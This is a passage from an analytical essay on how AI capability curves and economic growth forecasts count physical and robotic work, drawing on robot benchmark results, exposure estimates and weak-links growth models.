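A system reaches a level only if it performs that level's tasks accurately and consistently, so one video of a robot successfully loading a dishwasher isn't enough to place the robot at level 4.

The OECD rated AI at level 2 in manipulation, robotic intelligence and social interaction. It rated AI at about level 3 in language, vision, creativity, and the combined scale for knowledge, learning and memory, and between 2 and 3 in metacognition and critical thinking. It gave no single rating for problem solving, because planning software reached level 2 while language models could interpret harder problems but solved them unreliably.

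Rating each domain separately avoids the main problem with a summary curve, because rapid progress in language can't raise the rating for manipulation. It also helps answer questions about jobs. When the OECD (2026) matched its scales to occupations, it found that some occupations were more exposed to robotics and machine vision than to language systems.

The one-level gap between language and manipulation doesn't measure how far robots lag behind. Different experts wrote each scale, and nothing ensures that the step from 2 to 3 is equally large in both. The gap would be one level even if advancing a level took ten years in manipulation and two in language.

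The ratings also depend heavily on judgement. The OECD spent five years on the indicators, with 32 experts writing the technical chapters and another 25 reviewing them. Thousands of tests exist for language, but Elena Messina, who wrote the manipulation scale, found 11 suitable benchmark tasks at its lower levels and no benchmark that fully covered levels 4 or 5. For robotic intelligence, the experts relied on published research, workshops and interviews. Expert judgement therefore matters most in the domains that summary curves leave out, where outsiders can't easily check it.

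The OECD published the indicators in June 2025 but had finalised the ratings in November 2024. The ratings for language and problem solving are now badly out of date, since they describe models such as GPT-4o. The manipulation rating of level 2 is probably still about right. Level 3 requires a robot to work in moderately cluttered surroundings, and in July 2026 the top system in RoboDojo's simulation could not do this reliably. On one group of tasks it scored 22 out of 100 in familiar scenes and 1.6 when the researchers changed the background, lighting, objects and clutter.

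### Repeated tests in 2026

The BEHAVIOR Challenge is the closest thing to an annual test for household robots. It uses BEHAVIOR-1K, the same simulation as the 50 household tasks in the labour-market mapping. A two-armed robot has to move between rooms and complete a long chain of steps. The organisers rank entries by Q-score, which gives partial credit for the share of a task's goals that the robot achieves, according to the BEHAVIOR Challenge's *Challenge Leaderboard*. The Robot Learning Collective won in 2025. *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that came second in 2026 and compares the 2025 and 2026 rules.

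| | 2025, first place | 2026, second place |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 50 | 100 |
| Simulated homes | 3 | 7 |
| Time limit, as a multiple of average human time | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Tasks fully completed | 12.4% | 41.2% |
| Q-score | 0.260 | 0.615 |

Full completion more than tripled in about a year, despite a stricter time limit. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) reports that another system completed 45.4% of tasks on the public version of the 2026 test. The new tasks may be slightly easier, since people needed about six minutes on average in 2026 and closer to seven in 2025, but that difference seems too small to explain most of the gain.

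However, the challenge tests very little transfer. Developers receive 200 human demonstrations of each task, and the final test uses the same tasks with new starting arrangements. The system that He and colleagues built also switches between components trained for particular groups of tasks. Its score shows how well a robot can learn 100 known chores in simulation, not how well it would do in an unfamiliar home.

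A general-purpose model can now come close without such training. He and colleagues cite a system that used GPT-6 Astra with notes prepared from the demonstrations. It completed 37% of the 100 tasks with one attempt at each. Preparing and carrying out each task took more than 400 minutes on average, which is far too slow for ordinary use.

RoboDojo's results rose even faster. The best specialised system completed 8.8% of the simulated tasks on 3 July 2026, and a newer one completed 19.3% by 10 September. Astra, which had no training for the test, completed 22.5%, while the older GPT-5.5 completed 0.9% through the same interface. The tasks stayed the same, although the September entrants had more time to prepare. The human score of 76% is still more than three times Astra's.

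Tests on real robots also show improvement, but fewer of them allow a comparison over time. RoboArena evaluates robots at several sites, where people judge which of two systems did better without knowing which is which. The resulting ranking is reliable but doesn't show how much work the top system can do. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* reports that its developers' system succeeded in 57.9% of attempts at 12 tabletop tasks, compared with 26.7% for π0.5, but the developers chose the tasks.

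Leet and colleagues came closer to measuring a trend. They had nine general-purpose models control the same pair of real robot arms on six RoboDojo tasks, and plotted each model's score against its release date. The record score doubled every 53.9 days between July and October 2026, with a 95% interval of 36.1 to 59.5 days. The lowest cost per completed step fell to less than a sixth of its initial level.

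This is the doubling time of a score, so it can't be compared with the 20-month doubling time that METR estimated for Tesla's driving software. The pace also can't last, because the best models scored 45% to 48% and would pass 100% within about two months. The trend covers only four months and depends on the few models that set records. GPT-6 Astra, one of the models tested, also did all the grading.

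Most of the points came from partly finished tasks. Each attempt was limited to 40 actions, and many models were still making progress when they ran out. Five of the nine models stacked the bowls in at least 70% of attempts, but no model stood up both bottles. Leet and colleagues describe another experiment with much better results, in which Astra could also write programs to move the arms. It succeeded at least 80% of the time in seven of eight task set-ups, but took tens of minutes and cost tens of dollars.

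None of these results clearly moves one of Epoch AI's 14 tasks to a higher stage. BEHAVIOR involves no real objects, the real-robot tests mostly take place on a tabletop, and the two highest stages require deployment. Laundry and tidying are the most likely candidates for pilot use. The robotics company 1X said it would begin shipping its household robot, NEO, to American homes in 2026. But home use would count only if the robot worked without a remote operator, and Rivière and Denain doubted that NEO was autonomous even in its plant-watering demonstration.

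### Progress that summary curves miss

The low success rates on real robots are good evidence that summary curves overstate how capable AI is across all work, but much weaker evidence that the curves overstate how fast AI is improving. On BEHAVIOR, full completion rose by about 29 percentage points in a year. If real physical work improved that fast while the leading digital benchmarks had little room left to improve, the curves would understate AI's overall progress.

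Progress in robotics may speed up. Developers used to train a separate model for each task, but they now mostly start with a robot foundation model, trained on a broad range of data, and adapt it to particular tasks. Rivière and Denain cite a Toyota Research Institute study that compared the two approaches over 1,800 real attempts and 47,000 simulated ones. The foundation model matched or beat the specialised models on nearly every task. Better training data or larger models could therefore improve many physical skills at once, as happened with language.

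The roboticist Benjie Holson proposed a set of "Humanoid Olympics" challenges that were supposed to require abilities robots lacked, such as a sense of touch. Physical Intelligence's robots then turned a key and spread peanut butter using cameras alone. Holson told Scientific American that he had "wildly underestimated" what robots with only vision and simple grippers could do. However, the robots succeeded only about 52% of the time across the Olympic tasks.

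Driverless vehicles are the largest physical application of AI that benchmark-based curves leave out. Rivière and Denain describe self-driving cars as widely deployed, although robotaxis still operate only in certain areas and sometimes under human supervision. Caterpillar and Komatsu have supplied remote mines with thousands of autonomous trucks, which work almost continuously with little oversight. The 14 tasks include neither robotaxis nor mining trucks, so even this assessment of robots gives little weight to the physical work that AI already does most widely.

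The number of vehicles in service is a poor substitute for a benchmark, since it also depends on permits, prices and investment. A company could double its fleet without improving its software, or improve the software for a year while waiting for permission to expand. Establishing a usable trend would require regular counts of human interventions per mile on comparable roads.

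## Growth forecasts that count exposed tasks

Economists who forecast AI's effect on growth must decide how much to count each kind of work, just as the makers of summary curves do. Many start from exposure, an estimate of the share of tasks in a job or an economy that AI could do or speed up. To estimate it, they go through lists of tasks, usually from O*NET, and judge which ones AI can handle. A forecast that omits physical work treats that work's contribution as zero, whereas omitting it from a benchmark only leaves AI's success rate on it unknown.

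### Acemoglu's calculation

The best-known forecast of this kind is by the economist Daron Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, which first appeared as a draft in 2024. It estimates the gain in total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of combined labour and capital. The formula is

TFP gain = exposed share × profitable share × labour saving × labour's share of cost

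This is a version of Hulten's theorem, which says that a small cost saving in one part of the economy raises overall productivity by the saving multiplied by that part's share of GDP. For example, if tasks worth 2% of GDP become 10% cheaper, productivity rises by 0.2%.

Acemoglu put the share of exposed tasks at about 20% and assumed that companies would find it profitable to automate 23% of those tasks within ten years. AI would therefore affect 0.20 × 0.23 = 4.6% of all tasks. On those tasks it would save 27% of labour costs, the average of 14% in a study of customer service and 40% in an experiment on professional writing. Labour makes up about 57% of their cost, so total cost would fall by 0.27 × 0.57 = 15.4%. Multiplying 4.6% by 15.4% gives a TFP gain of 0.71% over ten years, or about 0.07 percentage points a year.

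That figure comes from the April 2024 draft, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). The May version lowered it to 0.66%, which corresponds to a cost saving of about 14% instead of 15%.

The evidence behind these numbers covers a narrow range of work. The 23% comes from a study of computer vision by Svanberg and colleagues, so using it here assumes that the economics of language models are similar. Both studies behind the 27% tested people working with text.

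Acemoglu corrected for one kind of coverage bias. The early evidence came from tasks that are easy for AI to learn, but some later gains would have to come from tasks that depend heavily on context and have no objective measure of success. Adjusting for this lowered his forecast of the ten-year gain to less than 0.53%, according to *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025), a comparison of 14 forecasts. The correction accounts for how hard tasks are to learn but does not add any gains from robots.

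### Where physical work drops out

In Goldman Sachs's March 2023 report, *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth*, Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues explicitly excluded physical work. They classed 13 of 39 O*NET work activities as exposed to AI, up to a difficulty of 4 on a seven-point scale, where level 4 includes tasks such as calculating the interest cost of financing a new building. They then assumed that occupations whose workers spend much of their time "outdoors or performing physical labor cannot be automated by AI".

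The estimate that AI could automate 25% of US work used a rule to limit which activities counted as exposed. Without that rule, the exposed activities would have included physical work such as checking whether bread has finished baking.

Hatzius and colleagues also tried dropping the rule. If AI worked with robots and other machinery to automate physical tasks, exposure would rise from 25% to 35%. Letting AI handle tasks of difficulty 6 instead of 4 raised it only to 27%. Exposure was therefore much more sensitive to the assumption about robots than to the assumed ability of the software. However, they published no growth estimate for the robot scenario. Their growth scenarios varied only task difficulty, the number of displaced workers and the speed of adoption.

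Acemoglu's forecast relies on what its abstract calls "existing estimates on exposure to AI", mainly ratings by Eloundou and colleagues of how much of each O*NET task a language model could do. A language model can't lay bricks, so bricklaying adds nothing to the exposed share. This exclusion comes from the ratings, since the forecast has no separate rule about physical jobs, and it makes no allowance for robots.

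The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group that analyses US fiscal policy, used the same ratings in its forecast, *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*. Arnon (2025) describes generative AI as performing "tasks that rely on digital tools and information processing". The forecast's list of omissions includes new products and AI's effect on innovation, but not robots.

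Physical occupations still have some exposure in these forecasts, presumably because they include paperwork, planning and other digital tasks. The Goldman and Penn Wharton figures for the same occupation groups differ a good deal:

| Occupation group | Goldman Sachs | Penn Wharton |
|---|---|---|
| Office and administrative support | 46% | 75.5% |
| Computing and mathematics | 29% | 62.6% |
| Farming, fishing and forestry | 28% | 9.7% |
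| Transport and moving materials | 11% | 20.0% |
| Construction and extraction | 6% | 8.9% |
| Installation, maintenance and repair | 4% | 13.1% |
| Cleaning and maintaining buildings and grounds | 1% | 2.6% |

Both forecasts give most physical occupations low exposure, but they disagree about how exposed office work is. Goldman's 28% for farming, fishing and forestry is hard to reconcile with a rule that excludes outdoor jobs. Exposure estimates depend heavily on judgement, even for the work they cover.

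Chopra, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025) state their scope most directly in *The Iceberg Index*: "physical automation through robotics is excluded here", because data on its adoption are immature. They catalogued more than 13,000 AI tools, used language models to infer which job skills each tool could perform, and weighted the skills by wages. Exposure came to 11.7% of US wage value, or about $1.2 trillion. Computing and technology jobs accounted for only 2.2%.

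The index measures what existing tools could do, and Chopra and colleagues say that it doesn't predict job losses or the speed of adoption. They describe it both as maximum technical exposure and as a conservative estimate of immediate exposure. Assuming that a skill AI has shown in one occupation carries over to others raises the estimate, while counting only tools already in production lowers it.

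Leaving out robots could also change which places appear most exposed. South Dakota and North Carolina have higher index values than California, largely because of office work. Tennessee's exposure is 1.3% when only technology jobs are counted and 11.6% on the full index. Including factory work that robots might do would raise the index further, presumably more in manufacturing states than elsewhere.

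### What a larger exposed share would change

Penn Wharton's exposed share is 40%, twice Acemoglu's, though both forecasts start from the same ratings and neither adds robots. According to Arnon, Acemoglu left out tasks that AI could do 50% to 90% of, after reading their score of 0.5 as exactly half. Arnon counted them at 70%. For tasks that AI could do 90% to 99% of, Arnon used 95% and Acemoglu used 75%.

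The effect of the exposed share is easy to calculate because the formula is a product. The table changes only that share and keeps Acemoglu's other figures from April 2024.

| Source of the exposed share | Exposed share | TFP gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Iceberg Index | 11.7% | 0.41% |
| Acemoglu | 20% | 0.71% |
| Goldman Sachs | 25% | 0.89% |
| Goldman Sachs, with robots | 35% | 1.24% |
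| Penn Wharton | 40% | 1.42% |
| Every task in the economy | 100% | 3.54% |

These figures are recalculations, not the forecasts' own results, and the shares are weighted differently, for example by workers in Goldman's and by wages in Penn Wharton's. The Iceberg figure may also be too low. Its index includes only tools that companies can already buy, so some of the discount for unprofitable tasks may not apply. Without that discount, the gain would be 1.8%.

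Adding ten percentage points of exposure for robots raises the gain by 0.35 percentage points, which is half of Acemoglu's original result but still small. Exposing every task gives a gain of only 3.5% over a decade, so the low forecast comes more from the assumptions about profitability and cost savings than from leaving out physical work.

The extra 0.35 points may also be too high, because the estimate assumes that robots would be worth using on 23% of the newly exposed tasks and would save as much as a chatbot does. Robots are expensive and usually work more slowly than people. If companies found robots profitable for only 5% of those tasks, the same ten points of exposure would add about 0.08 points.

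Other economists have reached much larger estimates with the same formula by choosing different inputs. According to Cunningham, Aghion and Bunel obtained a median gain of 0.68 percentage points a year, about ten times Acemoglu's.

Goldman's forecast is larger still, at almost 1.5 points a year for ten years after widespread adoption. It measures labour productivity rather than TFP and uses a different method. Hatzius and colleagues assumed that AI would displace about 7% of workers, most of whom would find slightly less productive jobs. They also assumed that partly exposed workers would become more productive at the rate found in studies of companies that had adopted earlier kinds of AI, which averaged about 3 points a year. The resulting forecast is about 20 times Acemoglu's, although neither includes robots.

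### GATE and the automation of everything

Epoch AI's GATE model treats physical work in the opposite way. It assumes that AI can eventually do every task, and that how soon depends only on effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for improvements in software.

The model in *GATE* (2025) orders all the tasks in the economy from least to most complex. Automation stays at its initial level until effective compute reaches a threshold. Each further tenfold increase in effective compute then automates the same additional share of tasks, until AI can do all of them. Suppose AI has automated 10% of tasks at the threshold and needs 100,000 times as much effective compute to automate the rest. That is five tenfold increases, so each one automates another 18% of all tasks. A 100-fold increase would bring the total to 46%.

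Growth in the model can be far faster than in Acemoglu's formula because automation adds workers as well as reducing the cost of existing work. Once AI can do a task, more computing power provides more "digital workers" to do it, and part of the extra output pays for still more computing power. The default settings also let people move freely to the tasks that AI can't yet do. With those settings, the model predicts growth of about 30% a year by 2035, according to Cunningham.

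Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE* acknowledges that the model assumes "disembodied AIs can perfectly substitute human labor across all tasks", when in practice they would probably need equipment such as robots. It notes that the distinction between cognitive and manual tasks is likely to matter a great deal, because AI has progressed more slowly in the physical world. The model omits the distinction partly to keep the computation manageable, and partly because good measurements are lacking of what physical tasks are worth and of how robots turn computing power into work.

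Users can make automation more gradual by increasing the amount of compute between the threshold and full automation. But that slows the automation of office and physical tasks alike, since tasks in the model differ only in complexity. Users could replace the formula with one that automates physical tasks last, but they would need the missing data to choose its shape.

GATE's creators don't treat its default results as a forecast. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* calls the default prediction of 23% growth in 2027 extremely unlikely. Ege Erdil, the lead author, said he did not expect US growth to average 30% a year over the next decade.

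Epoch AI therefore added three optional features that can slow growth: underinvestment in research, investors' uncertainty about AI, and difficulty in moving workers between tasks. None of them sets a separate pace for automating physical work. With the uncertainty feature, investors can fear that automation will stall before it reaches every task, but in the model it never stalls.

GATE can predict rapid growth before AI has automated every task. Cunningham quotes one result in which growth exceeds 20% a year when AI has automated 30% of tasks, and another in which growth is 12% a year when AI has automated 40%. The automated tasks could in principle all be digital. Whether growth could be that fast while people still did all the physical work depends on how strongly that work limits total output.

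### Two opposite errors

A forecast that sets the contribution of physical work to zero understates the gain if robots improve, while one that applies the rate of progress on digital tasks to all work overstates it if robots improve more slowly than software. GATE doesn't use benchmark scores, but its single scale could lead to the same overstatement, since much of the evidence that more compute makes AI more capable comes from digital tasks.

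An invented example shows the size of each error. Suppose that digital work makes up 55% of the economy and physical work 45%, that 60% of digital tasks become exposed to AI, and that Acemoglu's figures for profitability and cost savings apply to both kinds of work. The growth forecast then depends on how many physical tasks are exposed to robots.

| Physical tasks exposed | True TFP gain | Gain with physical work set to zero | Gain with the digital rate applied to all work |
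|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.25% | 1.17% | 2.13% |
| 40% | 1.81% | 1.17% | 2.13% |

If robots expose 5% of physical tasks, ignoring those tasks lowers the forecast by 0.08 points, while assuming they are as exposed as digital tasks raises it by 0.88. If robots expose 40%, ignoring physical tasks is the larger error, at 0.64 points against 0.32. The two errors are equal when physical exposure is half of digital exposure, here 30%. They are equal at half for any split between digital and physical work, as long as profitability and savings are the same for both.

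Robots are probably well below that halfway point today, since Rivière and Denain found autonomous robots in real use for hardly any household or industrial tasks. Zero is therefore likely to be a better estimate than the digital rate for the next few years, though that may change given how quickly robots improved in 2026.

The two errors can also occur in the same forecast and partly cancel out. A forecaster might ignore robots but assume that companies will adopt AI in nursing or management as easily as in programming. The total could then be about right even though the estimates for both digital and physical work were wrong.

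### The case for leaving robots out

It is reasonable to leave robots out of a ten-year forecast of generative AI, because the forecast covers a particular technology and even capable new machines take years to spread through the economy. Arnon finds that 40% to 50% of workers typically use a major new workplace technology by the end of its first decade. According to Hatzius and colleagues, the productivity booms from the electric motor and the personal computer began about 20 years after their invention. Useful household robots that arrived in 2028 would therefore probably add little to output by 2034, when Acemoglu's ten-year forecast ends. Hatzius and colleagues also thought physical tasks were less likely to be automated in the near term.

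This defence is weaker for forecasts that look further ahead. Penn Wharton projects that AI will have raised GDP by 3.7% by 2075. In its forecast, the affected share of GDP grows from just under 10% to about 15% over two decades, because exposed industries expand and automation becomes profitable for more of the exposed tasks. AI also saves more on each task as it improves. But the forecast doesn't allow for AI learning to do tasks that were originally rated as out of its reach. This in effect assumes fifty years without useful robots, which is a much stronger assumption than ten years without them.

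Generative AI and robotics are also less clearly separate now that language models can control robots. Goldman and Acemoglu could reasonably treat chatbots and robots as separate technologies when they made their forecasts, but forecasters who cover only generative AI can no longer assume it will have no direct effect on physical work.

Summaries often drop this limit, so readers can easily miss it. The International Center for Law & Economics' February 2026 review, *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets*, reports Acemoglu's result as the effect of "AI" on productivity, though it does explain that the estimate is deliberately conservative and that gains remain limited when AI excels at only some tasks.

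That review still used Acemoglu's 0.66% and presented Penn Wharton's 2025 forecast as a middle estimate. Third Way's *How will AI impact the federal budget*, apparently using Penn Wharton's estimates, puts GDP about 1.9% higher by 2035 instead of 1.5%. Penn Wharton may have updated its estimates, or Third Way may have used them differently.

Goldman Sachs has published a more cautious timetable since its first report. Its *AI may start to boost US GDP in 2027* forecasts that AI will add 0.4 percentage points to US growth by 2034, but still assumes that AI could automate about 25% of work in advanced economies. Even the bank's optimistic scenario concerns office work. *What is the US economy's potential growth rate* describes how artificial general intelligence could arrive and would eventually make people unnecessary for "knowledge-based work tasks".

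## Growth models in which physical work limits output

If AI speeds up cognitive work while physical work lags behind, the effect on total output depends on the elasticity of substitution (σ), which measures how easily one input can replace another. Architects using AI might draw ten times as many houses, but the extra drawings are of little use if nobody can build them, so σ is low. It is higher where a company can replace business trips with video calls, because digital work then substitutes for physical transport.

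A standard formula for combining the two kinds of work is

Y = [aC^ρ + (1 − a)P^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here Y is total output, C is cognitive work and P is physical work. People or machines can do either kind. If C and P both start at 1, the weight a is cognitive work's initial share of income. As σ approaches 1, the formula becomes Y = C^a × P^(1 − a).

In an invented example, a is 0.55, and AI multiplies cognitive output by ten while physical output stays the same.

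| σ | Total output after the tenfold rise | Total output with unlimited cognitive work | Physical work's share of income after the tenfold rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 times | 2.2 times | 89% |
| 1 | 3.5 times | No limit | 45% |
| 2 | 4.8 times | No limit | 21% |

At σ = 0.5, ρ is −1 and total output is 1/(0.55/10 + 0.45) = 1.98. More cognitive output shrinks only the first term in the denominator, so total output stays below 1/0.45, or about 2.2.

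If physical output had also risen tenfold, total output would have risen tenfold at any σ. A forecaster who used digital benchmarks as a guide to all work would predict this tenfold rise, which is five times the true figure at σ = 0.5 and about twice at σ = 2. The same unmeasured lag in robotics makes the forecast error much larger when σ is low.

σ hardly matters for small changes. A 10% rise in cognitive output adds 5.3% to total output at σ = 0.5 and 5.4% at σ = 2. Acemoglu's formula assumes small cost savings, so it could leave σ out.

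### Weak links

Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that AI may well speed up growth but that "weak links", essential tasks that stay slow while others speed up, will delay most of the gains. People today have about 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as computer users had in the 1970s, yet they are nowhere near 100 million times as productive. One weak link is deciding which matrix to invert, which a person still has to do even though a computer does the inversion instantly.

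The full model is in a paper by Jones and Tonetti (2026), *Past Automation and Future A.I*. Output depends on a large number of tasks with a σ below one between them, so no amount of one task can make up for the absence of another. Within each task, people and machines are perfect substitutes, and companies use whichever is cheaper. If a group of tasks earns a share s of GDP and machines become infinitely productive at all of them, GDP rises by a factor of

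(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

This is the same limit as in the example above, where s = 0.55 and σ = 0.5 give 2.2. Software accounts for about 2% of US GDP, so at σ = 0.5 an infinite supply of it would add about 2% to GDP. Jones and Tonetti assume that all cognitive work earns half of labour's income, or a third of GDP. With their preferred σ of 0.3, infinite productivity at that work would raise GDP by 18%.

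The journal version of Jones's essay gives a similar figure based on different inputs. It calculates that replacing all cognitive labour, which makes up 50% of economic inputs, would raise GDP by 19%, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), a post by the journal's managing editor. The formula gives that result at σ = 0.2. With the same 50% share, GDP would rise by 35% at σ = 0.3 and double at σ = 0.5. Small disagreements about σ therefore lead to very different estimates, even among economists who all put it below one.

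Jones and Tonetti offer two kinds of evidence for a σ of 0.3. The first is economists' estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. One review of many studies argues for an average of 0.3, while two recent papers found 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. These estimates are upper bounds on σ because companies can also respond to costs by moving whole tasks from people to machines.

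The second piece of evidence is the share of income that goes to computers. It rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the late 1990s and then fell to 3.0%, although computing power grew enormously and its price fell. If σ were above one, the fall in price should have raised the share. The decline is good evidence that σ is below one for computers, especially since companies kept finding new tasks for them, which pushed the share up. But we don't know how large that push was, so we can't use the decline to distinguish a σ of 0.2 from one of 0.6.

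Neither kind of evidence measures how easily cognitive work can replace physical work. Capital includes both office computers and bulldozers, and labour includes both accountants and roofers. The weak links in the model also aren't all physical. The tasks that Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep for decades include rewiring a renovated building and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, but also negotiating a delicate business deal.

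### Two projections, decades apart

To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti first estimated how automation contributed to past growth. They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in several US industries and judge how far companies had automated each one in each decade. By this count, machines did about a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023.

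Across private business, machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. If companies had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, at least 87% of the productivity growth since then would not have happened. Most of the benefit of automation thus came from moving more tasks to machines that kept improving.

These results depend heavily on ChatGPT's answers. When Jones and Tonetti halved the automation rate, the estimated minimum advantage of machines in private business fell from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. They call the paper preliminary and plan to repeat the exercise many times to check its consistency.

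Their simulations also include a feedback loop in which new ideas increase automation and automation helps produce new ideas. In the model, if machines keep improving at the pace of private business, US growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would be with constant growth. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people, growth approaches 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential task always requires a person.

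Those figures are from March 2026. In slides for a talk in May, Jones showed slightly faster growth in the first case and much faster growth in the second. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) reports that growth in the second case reaches 13% by 2040.

In the slower simulation, Jones and Tonetti compared a future in which people always keep 3% of tasks with one in which machines eventually take over all of them. The two paths were indistinguishable for 75 years. The pace at which machines improve matters much more than whether they can eventually do everything, but nobody has measured that pace well for physical work. Applying the computer industry's pace to the whole economy means assuming that robots will improve as fast as computers have.

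Jones and Tonetti regard the two simulations as extremes and think the outcome will probably fall between them. In his slides, Jones's example for physical work is self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than 20 years after a 2005 race organised by DARPA, the US defence research agency. But in a podcast interview that McDowell (2026) wrote up for Stanford's business school, Jones saw no reason why growth couldn't become significantly faster within 25 years.

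### Moravec's paradox in Restrepo's model

The economist Pascual Restrepo's 2025 model instead assumes that AI can do any job with enough computing power. As computing power grows, AI takes over every essential task, and labour's share of income falls towards zero. Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, adds the idea that machines need far more computing power for perception and movement than for reasoning.

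In Bara's illustration, replacing an hour of cognitive work takes 10^14 computing operations and replacing an hour of physical work takes 10^21, ten million times as many. People supply a billion hours of work a year. The world starts with 10^22 operations a year, and this grows by about 22% annually. AI can take over a kind of work once the available computing power matches the cost of replacing all those hours, which happens after

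t = ln(cost per hour × hours / initial computing power) / 0.2

years. For cognitive work the result is ln(10)/0.2, or about 11.5 years, and for physical work it is ln(10^8)/0.2, or about 92 years. Labour's share of income falls to about one half at the first date and reaches zero after the second.

These dates are very sensitive to how much computing the work requires, which nobody has measured. Bara assumed the amounts and calls them rough estimates. If physical work took a thousand times less computing, robots could take it over after 58 years instead of 92. If computing power doubled every six months, they could do so after only 13 years. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) cite that growth rate in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* for the cumulative computing power devoted to leading AI models.

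The starting figure is also doubtful. Bara's introduction puts the world's AI capacity at about 10^22 FLOPS, which normally means operations per second, but the example uses 10^22 operations per year, about 32 million times less. With the per-second figure and everything else unchanged, AI could already do all the cognitive work, and could do the physical work within six years. On the other hand, a billion hours is only a year's work for about 500,000 full-time employees, and a workforce a thousand times larger would add about 35 years to each date. The example therefore shows how a difference in the computation needed for each kind of work becomes a delay, but the 92 years shouldn't be used as a forecast.

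Bara also sets σ to 1, so physical work slows output without capping it. While people still do all the physical work, output in the illustration grows about 10% a year, half as fast as computing power. Physical workers keep half of all income, and would keep it indefinitely if AI could never do some essential part of their work. Jones and Tonetti's result requires both a σ below 1 and slow machines.

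### Removing weak links quickly

The most direct reply to the weak-links argument is that automation could remove the bottlenecks fast enough for growth to take off. Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (2026) modelled a network in which advances in one field of research help others. Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci (2026), in *Bridging Distant Ideas*, summarise the result as showing that growth can become explosive despite bottlenecks if tasks are automated fast enough. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites the same work on AI research, where the condition is that both software and hardware research are automated fast enough. It treats the result as indirect evidence, since the result shows what could happen in principle.

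Jones and Tonetti's own equations show why speed matters. If capital's share of income stays stable, output per person grows each year by roughly

x/(1 − σ)

plus whatever people gain by getting better at their tasks. Here x is the fraction of the remaining human tasks that machines take over in a year. Each takeover lets people concentrate on fewer tasks. With σ = 0.3, the recent rate of 1.7% a year gives growth of 2.4%, while a rate of 20% would give 29%. Weak links are thus compatible with very fast growth if they keep disappearing.

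But x has to include physical tasks. Once AI had taken over all the cognitive ones, x would depend entirely on how fast robots took over the rest, so rapid progress in software alone can't satisfy the condition for long. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) reaches an intermediate result with a model in which data from automated tasks helps to automate others. The last tasks are always automated slowly. Growth can still become explosive, though wages stagnate in the long run. The role of data matters for robots because far less data exists on handling objects than on writing text.

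### AI that speeds up robotics

AI could also help engineers build better robots. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, new ideas improve machines through a single stock of knowledge, and nobody can aim research at a particular bottleneck. Coey (2026) objects in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that companies would have intense incentives to aim it there. The invented example supports this. At σ = 0.5, a tenfold rise in cognitive output makes a unit of physical work 100 times as valuable relative to a unit of cognitive work. Doubling physical output would then raise the total from 2.0 to 3.6 times its original level, a gain of 80%. At σ = 2, the same doubling would add only 18%.

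Coey also doubts that the model's parameters will stay fixed. For example, AI may help scientists find and combine earlier results, which would make research more productive than it was during the decades Jones and Tonetti used.

Jones accepts that AI could help design robots, for example by running simulations of a hand until its grip works, and said in the podcast interview that this might take "maybe a decade of iteration". Bayesian Investor expects robots to match people at general physical work by around 2030, arguing that robot software mainly needs more computing and data, and that ordinary hardware engineering is now the main constraint. Once robots match people at this work, σ between human and machine work would stop mattering, because human labour would no longer be the weak link.

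The robot tests of 2026 contradict part of this argument. In RoboDojo's real-world tests, the arms could do every task under human control, so the AI systems failed because of their software. Software may improve quickly, as it did on several robot tests that year, but a date as early as 2030 requires that pace to continue, the improvements to carry over to unfamiliar places, and the robots to be built.

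Physical inputs would still limit output even if robots could do everything. In Growiec and colleagues' model, machines that act in the physical world complement the intelligence that directs them. Once AI can do all essential cognitive work, computers and robots become the scarce input. This constrains output less than a shortage of workers would, because factories can keep adding robots, whereas Jones and Tonetti assume the labour force grows by 1% a year. Jones suggests that land and natural resources could also become weak links, and Bayesian Investor mentions energy.

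### Getting more physical work done by people

Physical output could rise before robots are ready if AI made people better at physical work. Jones and Tonetti largely rule this out by assumption. In their model, a better computer raises the productivity of the tasks it performs but doesn't make people better at the tasks left to them. Coey suggests that people and machines may instead perform the bottleneck tasks together. For example, an AI system using a phone camera could tell an inexperienced technician which valve to close and could then check the result.

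AI guidance could raise output substantially even without robots. Suppose diagnosis takes a third of the time in every physical job and AI guidance eliminates it. People could then do 50% more physical work. At σ = 0.5, this would raise total output in the invented example from 2.0 to 2.8 times its original level. The gain is limited because people would still need time for lifting, drilling and travelling, however good their instructions. Surgery and plumbing also require practised manual skill, so a novice with perfect instructions could still do a bad job.

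Guidance could also help office workers move into physical jobs. Suppose 55% of workers do cognitive work, AI takes it over, and half of them move. The physical workforce would grow by 61%, and if the newcomers were as productive as everyone else, total output would reach 3.0 times its original level. In practice, they would need training, tools and a willingness to move, and many would start out much slower. Growiec and colleagues think manual workers may gain for a time at the expense of cognitive workers, because manual work may take longer to automate.

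### Shifts in spending

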